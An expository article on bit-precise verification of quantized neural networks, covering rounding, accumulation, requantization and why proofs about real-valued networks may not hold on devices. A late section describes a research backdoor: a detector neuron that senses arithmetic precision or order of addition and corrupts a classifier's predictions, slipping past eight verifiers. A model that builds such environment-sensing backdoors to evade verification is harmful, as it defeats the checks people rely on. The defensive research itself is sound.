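# Bit-precise formal verification of quantized neural networks

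## What a quantized network computes and what it means to verify one

A neural network is a function built from many small arithmetic steps, with constants set by fitting it to data. Formally verifying a network means trying to prove mathematically that this function has some property, or to find an input for which the property fails. For example, the property might be that tiny changes to a photograph never change the label the network assigns to it. A proof covers every input in a stated set, which is usually far too large to test exhaustively.

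Phones, cars and other embedded hardware commonly run *quantized* networks, which use small integers in place of the real or floating-point numbers used in training. Each layer rounds its results and clamps those that fall out of range. Bit-precise verification proves properties of this integer program, including its rounding and clamping. Most research on neural network verification instead treats the network as a function over the real numbers, computed without rounding, although no device computes that way.

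### A layer and its arithmetic

In a feed-forward network, values pass through a sequence of layers, and each unit of a layer (a neuron) computes one number from the numbers of the layer before. It multiplies every incoming value by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function:

$$x_i = \text{ReLU-}N\Big(b_i + \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j\Big), \qquad \text{ReLU-}N(v) = \min(\max(v, 0), N)$$

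The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. ReLU-N also turns anything above N into N. In a classifier, the last layer has one output per label, and the label with the largest output is the network's answer.

Developers usually train neural networks with 16- or 32-bit floating-point numbers. Multiplying and adding these numbers, and moving them to and from memory, takes most of the energy a network uses when it runs. According to *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021), going from 32 bits to 8 reduces memory use by a factor of 4 and the computation for matrix multiplication by a factor of 16. For language models, the memory savings alone can be reason enough to quantize. Google lists 69.9 GB for running its Gemma 4 31B model at 16 bits and 17.5 GB at 4 bits. Google's *Gemma 4 QAT models* describes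 a format for phones that reduces some parts of the smaller models to 2 bits.

Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, set out the scheme that Google's mobile software adopted. Two constants, the scale *s* and the zero point *z*, tie a stored integer *q* to a real value *r*. With *b* bits and unsigned integers,

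$$q = \text{clamp}\big(\text{round}(r/s) + z,\; 0,\; 2^b - 1\big), \qquad r \approx s\,(q - z)$$

where clamp replaces a number outside the range by the nearer end of it. The scale is the gap between neighbouring representable values. The zero point is the integer that stands for real zero, which therefore carries no error; this matters because networks routinely pad the edges of images with zeros. Suppose 8 bits have to cover values from about −1 to 3. Then *s* is 4/255, or roughly 0.0157, and *z* is 64. The value 0.5 becomes 96, which reads back as 0.502. The value 5 does not fit, so it becomes 255 and reads back as 2.996. Inside the range the rounding error never exceeds half a step, while the clipping error outside it has no such limit. A larger scale reduces clipping at the price of coarser rounding.

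The product of two 8-bit integers can need 16 bits, and a sum of 784 such products (one per pixel of a 28-by-28 image) can need 10 more. Hardware therefore keeps the running sum in a wide register, the accumulator, typically of 32 bits. The bias enters this sum as a 32-bit integer too, because one bias value goes into many outputs and an error in it would push them all the same way. But the next layer expects 8-bit inputs again. Getting back to 8 bits is *requantization*: the device rescales the sum, rounds it, adds the zero point of the output and clamps. With subscripts *w*, *x* and *y* for weights, inputs and output, and lower and upper limits *l* and *u*, the whole layer is

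$$q_y = \text{clamp}\Big(z_y + \text{round}\Big(\frac{s_w s_x}{s_y}\Big[q_b + \sum_j (q_{w,j} - z_w)(q_{x,j} - z_x)\Big]\Big),\; l,\; u\Big)$$

Setting *l* to the integer that represents zero gives the ReLU, and setting *u* to the integer that represents N gives the cap, so the activation function needs no separate step.

### One neuron by hand

Fixed-point numbers are the simplest case of this scheme. The zero point is 0 and the scale is a power of two, so rescaling is a bit shift. In the format QF, with F fractional bits, a stored integer *n* represents *n*/2^F, so the step in Q2 is 1/4. Negative numbers use two's complement, in which the leading bit of a B-bit word counts as −2^(B−1) instead of +2^(B−1). Six bits cover the integers −32 to 31, which represent −8 to 7.75 in Q2. For example, the word 000011 is the integer 3 and represents 0.75, while 111110 is −2 and represents −0.5.

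Take a neuron with two inputs, weights 0.8 and −0.6, bias 0.3 and cap 2. Multiplying the constants by 4 and rounding gives the stored weights 3 and −2 and the stored bias 1. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, use the following rule, in which bars mark stored integers and int drops the fractional part:

$$\bar{x} = \text{clamp}\Big(\bar{b} + \text{int}\Big(2^{-F} \sum_j \bar{w}_j \bar{x}_j\Big),\; 0,\; 2^F N\Big)$$

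Let the inputs be 1.5 and 0.5, stored as 6 and 2.

1. The weighted sum is 3·6 + (−2)·2 = 14. Each product carries four fractional bits, so this 14 stands for 14/16.
2. Dividing by 4 to return to two fractional bits gives 3.5, and dropping the fraction leaves 3.
3. Adding the bias gives 4.
4. The clamp to the range 0 to 8 changes nothing, and the output 4 stands for 1.0.

In exact arithmetic, the original neuron outputs 1.2, which is 0.2 more than the quantized neuron. Rounding the constants accounts for 0.075 of the difference, and dropping the fraction accounts for 0.125. With inputs of 3 and 0, the sum is 36 and the result before clamping is 10, so the cap reduces the output to 8, which represents 2.0.

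### Specifications and counterexamples

A specification requires the output to meet a condition ψ whenever the input meets a condition φ, so φ(x) must imply ψ(f(x)) for every input x. A verifier usually works on the negation and looks for a counterexample, an x that satisfies φ(x) while f(x) violates ψ. If the verifier can show that none exists, it has proved the specification. VNN-LIB, the field's common language for posing these problems, states them in the negated form. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a query as satisfiable if some input meets all its conditions, so "unsatisfiable" means that a property written this way holds.

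Suppose the specification for the neuron above is that the output is at least 0.8 whenever the first input is within 0.25 of 1.5 and the second is within 0.25 of 0.5. Only nine such input pairs exist in Q2, with stored values 5, 6 or 7 for the first number and 1, 2 or 3 for the second. Checking all nine reveals a violation at the stored pair (5, 3), which gives a sum of 9. This becomes 2 after rescaling and 3 with the bias, so the output is 0.75. If the specification had required only 0.75, all nine pairs would have passed, which would have proved that the neuron satisfies it. Enumeration quickly becomes infeasible as the number of inputs grows. If every pixel of a 28-by-28 image may go up or down by one grey level, there are up to 3^784 images to check, or about 10^374.

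That image problem is an instance of *local robustness*, the property on which most of the literature tests its methods. Given an input *a* with label *c* and a distance ε, it requires

$$\max_i |x_i - a_i| \le \varepsilon \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{the network labels } x \text{ as } c$$

for every x. A counterexample is an adversarial attack, a barely altered input that gets a different label. The property is local in that a proof for one photograph carries no guarantee for the next, and it does not require *c* to be the correct label in the first place. There is also a small trap in the output condition. Giacobbe and colleagues write it as "no output exceeds output *c*", which lets ties pass. Over the reals ties are rare, but coarse integers tie easily, so a careful specification has to settle which label wins.

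Specifications can also relate two runs of a network. Giacobbe and colleagues asked how much a network's predicted mathematics scores could differ between two students who are identical except for gender. Here the input condition covers a pair of students, and the output condition bounds the difference between their predicted scores.

A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a false property proved. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it settles every case with a proof or a counterexample. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use a weaker definition, calling a verifier complete if it answers "true" for every true property. They point out that a search for attacks on the deployed network would then be complete if it answers "true" whenever it finds none. The first, stronger definition is the useful one here. Of the two properties, only soundness is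 essential to a safety argument, and the field's annual competition penalizes wrong answers heavily. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that a correct answer earned 10 points, no answer earned 0 and a wrong answer lost 150.

### Tools for the search

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver takes a logical formula and either finds values for its variables that make it true or proves that none exist. The variables can be bit strings of fixed length, and the formula can apply processor operations to them, such as shifts and additions that wrap around on overflow. *FixedSizeBitVectors* (Barrett, Fontaine and colleagues, 2010) is the standard definition of these operations for SMT solvers. Because a quantized network consists only of processor operations, a formula of this kind can match it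 bit for bit.

An integer linear program is a list of linear inequalities over variables that must take whole-number values, and mature software can find a solution or show that none exists. Weighted sums already fit this form, and rounding and clamping can be expressed in it with extra variables. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses this approach in a sound and complete verifier for the quantization scheme of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

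Abstract interpretation trades completeness for speed. It propagates a simple region containing all the inputs through the network. For the neuron above, stored inputs in [5, 7] and [1, 3] give a sum in [9, 19], a rescaled value in [2, 4] and an output in [3, 5], which here is exactly the true range. In later layers, the bounds can become loose. If a second neuron always has the same value as this one and the next layer subtracts the two, the result is always 0, but interval arithmetic yields [−2, 2] because the intervals don't record that the two values are equal. A proof from such bounds is valid, but a failure to prove may mean only that the bounds were loose. Huang and colleagues therefore start with a quick heuristic search for counterexamples, then try interval bounds, and use the integer program for the cases that remain.

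### One set of weights, several functions

All of this assumes that the network computes a definite function, which a file of weights alone does not determine. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, distinguish a network from its *interpretations*. The same network computes one function over the real numbers, another in 32-bit floating point and another in *k*-bit fixed point. Even the small neuron has at least six interpretations.

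| Arithmetic | Inputs 1.5, 0.5 | Inputs 0.25, 0.75 | Inputs 1.75, 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights, exact | 1.2 | 0.05 | 1.25 |
| Stored weights, exact | 1.125 | 0.0625 | 1.1875 |
| Q2, sum rounded towards zero | 1.0 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Q2, sum rounded down | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Q2, sum rounded to nearest, ties up | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Q2, each product rounded towards zero | 1.0 | 0 | 1.25 |

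The last five rows share the same stored weights and bias. Rounding towards zero and rounding down agree whenever the sum is not negative, so the difference is easy to overlook. Giacobbe and colleagues define their rule as rounding towards zero but implement it as a right shift of the bits, which rounds down.

Such differences can change the result of verification. In exact arithmetic on the stored weights, the neuron's output is at least 0.8125 throughout the region in the earlier specification, so the property "at least 0.8" holds. The counterexample already found shows that it fails in Q2. Both results would be correct, because they concern different functions. A claim of proof therefore has to specify the arithmetic. For fixed point, *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) does this with the total number of bits,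 the number of fractional bits, a rounding mode, and an overflow mode for results that do not fit. As the table's last row indicates, one also has to know at which points the device rounds. Even a published standard may not settle this. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification*, written for makers of mobile hardware, states that some implementations may deviate slightly and not be bit-exact.

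Soundness also depends on the arithmetic a proof assumes. Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its proofs hold for the exact real-valued function, and practically sound if they hold for the network as deployed. They show that the first does not imply the second. The first version of VNN-LIB gave users no way to state which kind of numbers they meant, but in version 2.0 every query declares its number types. One option is "real". Roy and colleagues explain that a user who chooses it permits the solver to reason over real numbers and accepts that the answer may be wrong for the model that runs. Whether a counterexample is valid can also depend on the arithmetic. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues ran each counterexample through one fixed version of a standard runtime program, and let it overrule another tool's proof only if the violation appeared exactly in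 that run. They concede that the verdict can still depend on numerical details of the run when a counterexample is very close to the boundary of a property.

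## Why a proof for the real-valued network can fail after quantization

Most verifiers reason about real-valued networks, so the easiest way to verify a quantized network would be to prove the property for the original and then quantize the network. But the property may not hold after quantization. Giacobbe and colleagues gave an example, small enough to work through by hand, in which a property holds for the original network and for a very coarsely quantized version but fails for a version in between. This is surprising because every extra bit makes the rounding finer, so one would expect the property to hold at the intermediate precisions too.

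### Removing one bit at a time

The example is a chain of three neurons:

$$h = \frac{x}{2}, \qquad g = 1 - h, \qquad y = \frac{3g}{2}$$

All the constants are multiples of 1/2, so even a format with one fractional bit stores them exactly. Errors can only arise when the device drops the fraction after each step. For the input x = 3/2, the values are:

| Arithmetic | h | g | y | Is y above 0.3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
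| Exact | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 | yes |
| 3 fractional bits | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 | yes |
| 2 fractional bits | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | no |
| 1 fractional bit | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | yes |

With 2 fractional bits, h = 3/4 and g = 1/4 are exact, but the last neuron's result of 3/8 is truncated to 1/4. With 1 fractional bit, h is truncated from 3/4 to 1/2. Since g = 1 − h, this raises g from 1/4 to 1/2. The last neuron multiplies g by 3/2 to get 3/4, which is truncated to 1/2.

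So the property "y exceeds 0.3" holds over the reals and with 3 fractional bits, fails with 2, and holds again with 1. Checking only the versions with 3 and 1 fractional bits would not reveal the failure with 2. Giacobbe and colleagues note that a classifier's decision boundary can lie between the output with 2 fractional bits and the other two outputs, so that the version with 2 assigns the input a different label.

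### Why the errors do not shrink in order

An extra fractional bit halves the largest error that one rounding can make, but the actual error depends on the digits lost and may not shrink. In the example, y is 1/8 too high with 1 fractional bit and 1/8 too low with 2, so the extra bit changed only the sign of the error.

Rounding to the nearest value can behave this way even for a single number. Giacobbe and colleagues give the example of 5/16, which rounds to 1/2, 1/4 and 3/8 with 1, 2 and 3 fractional bits if ties go up, with errors of +3/16, −1/16 and +1/16. When a single positive number is rounded towards zero, more bits can only move the result up towards the exact value. But a negative weight turns an underestimate into an overestimate, as happened at g, and a trained network contains many negative weights. The sums in the next layer then combine the errors of different neurons, which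 may cancel or add up.

Higham's lecture *Accuracy and Stability of Numerical Algorithms* (2013) gives an example of rounding errors adding up. The Vancouver Stock Exchange started a share index at 1000 in January 1982. By November 1983 the index stood at 520, about half its correct value, although the exchange seemed to be doing well. The exchange had rounded the index down at every recalculation, and thousands of tiny losses had accumulated.

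Higham also shows that agreement between two precisions does not mean that both are right. The number $e^{\pi\sqrt{163}}$ comes out as 262537412640768744.00 when computed with 20 digits, and 25 digits only add more zeros. With 30 digits it is 262537412640768743.999999999999, so the last digit before the decimal point is 3, not 4. Similarly, if two quantized versions of a network give the same answer, that does not show the answer is right.

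If a classifier's two highest scores are nearly equal, even a very small quantization error can change the label.

### Three kinds of wrong verdict

Verifying the real-valued network can lead to wrong conclusions about the quantized one in three ways, and the same chain of neurons illustrates all of them.

A property that holds for the original network can fail after quantization. With 2 fractional bits, for example, the device violates "y exceeds 0.3" even though the proof for the original network is correct.

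Quantization can also make a false property true. At x = 3/2, the claim "y exceeds 0.4" is false over the reals, where y is 0.375, but true with 1 fractional bit, where y is 0.5. A developer might retrain or reject a network based on the real-valued result, even though the quantized network would have worked.

Finally, both networks can violate a property, but at different inputs. Suppose y has to exceed 0.4 for every x from 1 to 2. A verifier for the real-valued network may return x = 3/2 as its counterexample. On the device with 1 fractional bit, this input gives 0.5, which satisfies the property, but x = 2 gives 0, which violates it. Checking only the verifier's counterexample on the device could therefore wrongly suggest that the device satisfies the property.

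Of the three, losing a property is the most dangerous and the hardest to notice. A developer can run a counterexample on the device to see what happens, but a proof provides no input to test.

### How often verdicts differ on a real task

Giacobbe and colleagues measured this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained an 890-neuron classifier with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and 10 outputs. They then quantized it to each width from 6 to 10 bits, with 2 to 6 fractional bits, while keeping the input pixels at 8 bits. For each of 300 test images, they checked whether changing pixels by at most 1 grey level each (2 for the last 100 images) could alter the label. They used a bit-exact SMT encoding for the quantized networks and Reluplex, a complete verifier for ReLU networks over the reals, for the original. At least one method timed out on 56 images,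 leaving 244 with a verdict at every width.

| Bits | Images labelled correctly | Original robust, quantized attackable | Original attackable, quantized robust | Attackable, but gradient search found no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.4% | 25.0% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| 7 | 91.8% | 6.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 92.2% | 2.9% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 9 | 94.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 95.5% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

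The original network was proved robust on 223 of the 244 images. Of those 223 proofs, 61 did not hold for the 6-bit network, 7 did not hold at 8 bits, and only 1 did not hold at 9 and 10 bits.

The 6-bit figure probably overstates the role of attacks. That network mislabels 65 of the 244 images even when they are unaltered. If the paper counts a mislabelled image as attackable, as its accuracy figures suggest, then at least 52 of the 61 false proofs concern images that the 6-bit network already gets wrong. Those proofs would still be false, but an ordinary accuracy test would have revealed the network's errors. The results at 8 bits and above are better evidence of the role of attacks, because accuracy there is close to the original network's 94.7%.

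Robustness also changed irregularly with precision in this larger network, as it had in the small example. Some images were robust at 7 bits but attackable at 9 and 10, while some attacks that worked at 7 bits failed at 8. Where both the original and the quantized network were attackable, Giacobbe and colleagues checked whether the attack found on the original also worked on the quantized version. The attack failed in 1 of 13 cases (8%) at 6 bits and in 4 of 20 (20%) at 10 bits. They read the increase as a sign that higher precision requires more targeted attacks, but these counts are too small to establish a trend.

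### Attacking the quantized network directly

Instead of verifying the original network, a developer could search for attacks on the quantized network and take an unsuccessful search as a sign of robustness. The last column of the table gives the results of a common search method, which repeatedly nudges every pixel in the direction that most increases the network's error. The method found every attackable image at 10 bits but missed 4 of the 33 at 7 bits.

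Rounding makes such a search harder. Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) explain in *Breaking TinyML* that a quantized function is a staircase whose slope is zero on every step and undefined at the edges, so the slope gives an attacker no direction to follow. They got around this by training an ordinary network to imitate an 8-bit one, attacking the imitation, and then using the same altered images on the 8-bit network. This worked considerably better than the standard attacks they compared it with, and they suspect that earlier studies found 8-bit networks robust partly because the attacks were unsuitable.

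The obstacle is not always serious. *AERIAL* (2026) tested networks that classify recordings of brain activity and found that attacks transferred almost perfectly between the 32-bit and 8-bit versions in both directions. One 8-bit network classified about 22.6% of recordings correctly under direct attack and about 22.8% under attacks computed on the 32-bit original. But even when such attacks work well, failing to find one proves nothing about the inputs the search did not try.

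### A property that ordinary testing would not reveal

Quantization can also change properties other than local robustness. Giacobbe and colleagues trained their predictor of mathematics scores, which range from 0 to 100, on a public dataset of 1,000 students. The inputs included gender, the parents' level of education and whether the student had taken a preparation course. In the data, male students scored 68.73 on average and female students 63.63.

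Giacobbe and colleagues bounded how far the network's predicted scores can differ between two students who differ only in gender. They encoded two copies of the network in one formula, one for each student, and used a solver to search for a pair whose scores differ by more than β. They raised β until the solver proved that no such pair exists. The resulting bound holds for every possible pair, including those that never occur in the data.

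| Bits | Mean test error | Proved bound on the gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.46 | 22 points |
| 7 | 4.14 | 17 points |
| 8 | 4.37 | 16 points |
| 9 | 4.38 | 15 points |
| 10 | 4.59 | 15 points |

(The largest gap is 22 points in the paper's table but 21 in its text.) The test error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6, and was slightly lower at 6 bits than at 10. A developer who chose the width by test error would have had no reason to avoid 6 bits, even though the possible gap between two otherwise identical students is almost 50% larger at 6 bits than at 10.

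In this experiment the gap never shrank as the number of bits decreased, which surprised Giacobbe and colleagues. The experiment used only one network trained on one small dataset, and the chain of three neurons shows that other properties need not follow this pattern.

### Quantization can also make a network more robust

Quantization sometimes makes a network more robust to attack, so the original network cannot be treated as the best case. Suppose an attack shifts a neuron's value by 0.02 and the device rounds to the nearest multiple of 0.25. Usually the old and new values round to the same multiple, and the shift disappears. In about 8% of cases, a rounding boundary lies between them and the shift grows to 0.25. Which effect matters more depends on the network and the attack.

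In experiments, quantization has made some networks more robust and others less so. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness* (2024) found that image classifiers with fewer bits withstood weak attacks better, although none of the undefended ones withstood attacks of the usual strength. *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) reports gains in robustness for some quantized language models that write code, and suggests that low precision may force a model to rely on essential features. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) found that image classifiers kept most of their ordinary accuracy down to about 5 bits but became easier to fool, because the disturbance grew from layer to layer. In *Recti-Q* (2026), 4-bit weights hardly affected standard accuracy but made the networks considerably worse on unfamiliar or distorted images. In *CrowdCC* (2026), a study of networks that count people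 in photographs, 8-bit conversion reduced the damage from image corruption in 60 comparisons and increased it in 44.

Most of these results come from trying particular attacks or distortions, so they can miss attacks that would succeed. Formal verification does not have this problem, but its results are also mixed. Huang and colleagues found real-valued networks more robust against small changes and quantized ones more robust against large changes. *QVIP* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) verified digit classifiers with 4 to 10 bits, all more than 96% accurate. The largest change that an image could tolerate averaged 5 grey levels at 4 bits and 9 at 6 bits, counting only the images for which the computation finished (59 and 68 out of 100). More bits improved robustness when training had already simulated the rounding, but not when quantization came after training. *QEBVerif* (2022) compared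 an 8-bit network with a 4-bit one and found that only the 4-bit network became much less robust as the permitted change grew. Fewer bits may well reduce robustness more often than not, but that does not justify transferring a proof in either direction.

### Are 8 bits enough?

The worst results above are for widths below 8 bits, and many devices use 8 bits or more. Giacobbe and colleagues' results become much better as the width grows, but good accuracy at 8 bits does not mean that the quantized network makes the same decisions as the real-valued one.

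Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, ran five public networks through the standard conversion software for phones and servers, then compared each converted network's decisions with the original's on 7,854 images or 1,938 sentences. All 34 conversions that kept strict 32-bit floating point reproduced every decision. Four 8-bit conversions of image classifiers by the recommended methods kept accuracy within a percentage point of the original but changed between 2.4% and 4.1% of decisions. In one case, accuracy fell by 0.15 points because the conversion corrected 102 errors and introduced 114 new ones. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) describes earlier studies of language models in which accuracy stayed the same even though many answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse.

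Where quantization caused little loss of accuracy, most of the changed decisions were on images for which the original network's two highest scores were almost equal. A robustness proof has to cover the worst input in a region, and an attacker deliberately pushes an image towards the point where two labels tie. The original and quantized networks are most likely to disagree near that point, so a low rate of disagreement on ordinary photographs is weak evidence that they agree on the inputs that matter for the proof.

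Rane's findings suggest a useful test that requires little computation. A set of 200 images with nearly tied scores, selected before conversion, was enough to flag all 40 converted image classifiers that changed at least 0.5% of decisions. Such a test can reveal disagreement between the original and converted networks but cannot rule it out.

The same goes for the single false proof at 10 bits in Giacobbe and colleagues' study. A developer may reasonably accept an error rate of 1 in 223 for some purposes, but that rate is a statistical estimate from one network and a few hundred images, not a proof about the device. Nothing in the false proof distinguishes it from the other 222, so finding it requires checking the quantized network itself.

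Even that check applies to only one build. Conversion software commonly chooses the scales by running the network on a sample of inputs, a step called calibration. When Rane repeated the 8-bit conversion of one image classifier with the same software but a different sample of 256 images, the two builds disagreed on 3.44% of decisions, almost as often as the first build disagreed with the original. In *AERIAL*, a simulated 8-bit network and the version compiled for the actual hardware agreed on only about 97% of inputs. A bit-precise proof covers only the build whose integers and rounding it encodes, so a developer who recalibrates the network needs a new proof.

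## Writing down the arithmetic the device performs

Verifying a particular build starts with an exact description of what it computes, which a network file rarely contains in full. The two layer formulas given earlier put the bias in different places, and neither specifies how wide the accumulator is, what happens when a sum overflows, or how the device multiplies by the factor $s_w s_x/s_y$. Compilers also merge neighbouring layers, which removes some rounding steps. In floating point, even the order of the additions can change the result.

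### Adding up the products

Whether a property holds can depend solely on where the device adds the bias. The two-input neuron from earlier adds its bias after rescaling, as a number with two fractional bits. For the stored inputs 5 and 2, the weighted sum is 11. Rescaling gives 2 and adding the bias gives 3, so the output is 0.75, below the required minimum of 0.8. If the device instead adds the bias to the wide sum, the bias of 0.3 can have four fractional bits, like the products, and its stored value is 5. The sum is then 16, rescaling gives 4, and the output of 1.0 meets the requirement.

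TensorFlow Lite (now LiteRT), Google's software for phones, adds the bias to the wide sum, as in the earlier general layer formula. *Issue Replicating TF-Lite Conv2D Quantized Inference Output*, a developer's forum post, gives the same order of steps for a convolution, a layer that applies the same weights at every position of an image.

A short calculation can often rule out overflow in the sum. Once the device has subtracted the zero points, 8-bit weights and inputs lie between −255 and 255, so the product of a weight and an input is at most 65,025 in absolute value. A signed 32-bit accumulator can hold the sum of 33,025 such products, and a layer that reads a 28-by-28 image needs only 784. But a 16-bit accumulator may be too small for even one product. The description must then state whether the hardware wraps around or saturates (stops at the largest representable value).

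The order of addition matters when an accumulator saturates, but not when it wraps around. For example, suppose an 8-bit accumulator with a range of −128 to 127 adds 100, 50 and −60 in that order. With wraparound, 150 becomes −106, and the last addition wraps back to the correct total of 90. With saturation, 150 becomes 127 and the total is 67. If the device adds −60 before 50, it gets 90 in both cases.

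Rescaling can overflow too. The documentation of gemmlowp, a Google library for 8-bit matrix multiplication, describes an older method that multiplies the sum by an ordinary integer and risks overflow. The newer method avoids this with a fixed-point multiplication.

### Multiplying by the requantization factor

The factor is usually a fraction between 0 and 1, but published kernels, the routines that carry out individual layers, apply it with integer arithmetic rather than floating-point multiplication. The XNNPACK library (Google, 2019) accepts the factor as a 32-bit floating-point number and converts it in advance into an integer multiplier and a shift. At run time, the device multiplies the sum by the integer and shifts the product to the right, with rounding.

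That code contains two versions of the calculation. For a factor of 0.25, one version multiplies by 2^30 and then removes 32 binary places in two stages, first 31 and then 1, rounding each time. A sum of 1 becomes 0.5 in the first stage, which rounds up to 1. The second stage halves this to 0.5 and rounds up to 1 again, although the exact result is 0.25. The other version rounds once and gives 0. The code of ruy, another matrix library (Google, 2020), also rounds once but rounds ties upwards, whereas the single-rounding version in XNNPACK rounds them away from zero.

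The table compares these rules with a 32-bit floating-point multiplication that sends ties to the even neighbour, the usual default.

| Sum × factor | Exact | Floating-point multiply | Integer, rounded twice | Integer, rounded once, ties up | Integer, rounded once, ties away from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 × 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −2 × 0.25 | −0.5 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
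| 5 × 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, the single-rounding columns differ instead because 0.1 has no exact binary form. XNNPACK keeps the 24 significant bits of the floating-point number, which is slightly more than 0.1, so the product is just above one half and rounds to 1. TensorFlow Lite's 31-bit multiplier is slightly less than 0.1, so a single rounding gives 0. In floating-point arithmetic, the product rounds to exactly 0.5, and this tie then rounds to 0.

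It can be hard to find out which rule a given build uses. TensorFlow's source code has a compile-time switch between single and double rounding. CMSIS-NN, a library for Arm microcontrollers, has its own switch, which developers must set to match. A single build can still use both rules. For *Mixed rounding behavior in quantized model using TFL Interpreter*, a developer built a tiny 8-bit model for each of seven operations, searched for an input on which the two formulas differ, and ran it on the reference code of TensorFlow 2.21.0. Fully connected layers, ordinary convolutions and averages rounded once. Additions, subtractions, multiplications and depthwise convolutions (which process each channel separately) rounded twice.

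This may explain why the developer's reimplementation in the earlier forum post matched TensorFlow Lite exactly on depthwise convolutions, but was off by about 1% on many values in ordinary ones.

In *Standardize TFLM Reference Kernels to Single Rounding Requantization*, veblush reports that double rounding is off by one in about 1.8% of results. The proposal describes developers who test a model with single rounding on a desktop computer and then deploy it on a microcontroller that rounds twice. Merging layers can have a similar effect. In *CMSIS-NN pass issue*, a user named markii compiled the same part of a network once as a single function and once as two, and some outputs differed, always by exactly 1.

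Ordinary test inputs may miss such differences. A better method, used in the seven-operation test, is to look for inputs on which the candidate rules disagree and run those on the device.

### Floating point and the order of addition

Many compressed networks still do some or all of their arithmetic in floating point. A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant bits and an exponent, so the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. Single precision (32 bits) has 24 significant bits, and just above 2^24 it can represent only even integers. Computing 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 from left to right therefore gives 0 in single precision, because the first sum is rounded back to 2^24, but 1 in double precision (64 bits). Single precision also gives 1 if the device subtracts first.

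In shorter formats, much smaller numbers have the same effect:

| Format | Significant bits | Smallest power of two that absorbs an added 1 | Largest finite value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double precision | 53 | 2^53 | about 1.8 × 10^308 |
| Single precision | 24 | 16,777,216 | about 3.4 × 10^38 |
| float16 | 11 | 2,048 | 65,504 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 256 | about 3.4 × 10^38 |
| 8-bit, E4M3 | 4 | 16 | 448 |
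| 8-bit, E5M2 | 3 | 8 | 57,344 |

A program that counts up by ones in bfloat16 gets stuck at 256. Accelerators therefore often multiply in a short format and add in single precision, so a description of the arithmetic must give the format of the sum as well as that of the inputs. It must also give the order of the additions, which depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together, and may vary from run to run.

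### Networks that detect where they are running

Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical from practical soundness and use a single sum, 1 + 1 + 2^24 − 2^24 in single precision, to show that a verifier can have the first without the second. A verifier that uses interval arithmetic rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. If it works from left to right, every step is exact and it returns the interval [2, 2]. A device that starts with 2^24 and then adds the ones loses both to rounding and returns 0. The interval contains the real-valued sum but not the device's output.

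Szász and colleagues prove that, under any fixed rounding mode, the device's output can fall outside the verifier's bounds if the device may add in any order. If the device uses one known order, a verifier that uses the same order, precision and rounding computes bounds that contain the output. Otherwise, the verifier must find the order that gives the most extreme result. Sorting the numbers does not reliably find this order, and Szász and colleagues suspect that the problem is NP-hard in general.

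To test existing verifiers, they added a hidden backdoor to a digit classifier. A detector neuron computes a sum like the one above and changes the network's predictions if the result reveals a particular precision or order of addition. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. Another, running on a graphics processor with the PyTorch library, scored 0.11% when given images one at a time and 98.11% when given batches of ten.

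A sound verifier should refuse to certify any image for such a network. Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers on the first 100 test images, using one detector for precision and three for order, of increasing difficulty:

| Verifiers | Precision | Order, easy | Order, medium | Order, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | missed | found | missed | missed |
| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | missed | found | found | missed |

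Szász and colleagues say these verifiers succeeded on the medium detector by luck, because they either compute wider intervals than necessary or happen to add in a different order.

The test is strict in that the verifiers fail it by missing a behaviour that is possible but that nobody observed. The hard detector never triggered in any of the eight environments tested. The attacker must also choose the weights and know the target machine. The attack does not show how often proofs fail for networks without a backdoor. The problem largely disappears for integer networks, because integer sums are the same in every order unless the accumulator saturates.

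### Certificates that allow for rounding error

When the order is unknown, a verifier can bound the rounding error for all orders at once. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, does this for a very fast robustness check. Let the margin *m* be the highest score minus a competing label's score. A Lipschitz constant *L* limits how fast the margin can change, so moving the input by at most ε changes the margin by at most *L*ε. In exact real arithmetic, the label cannot change if *m* > *L*ε for every competing label.

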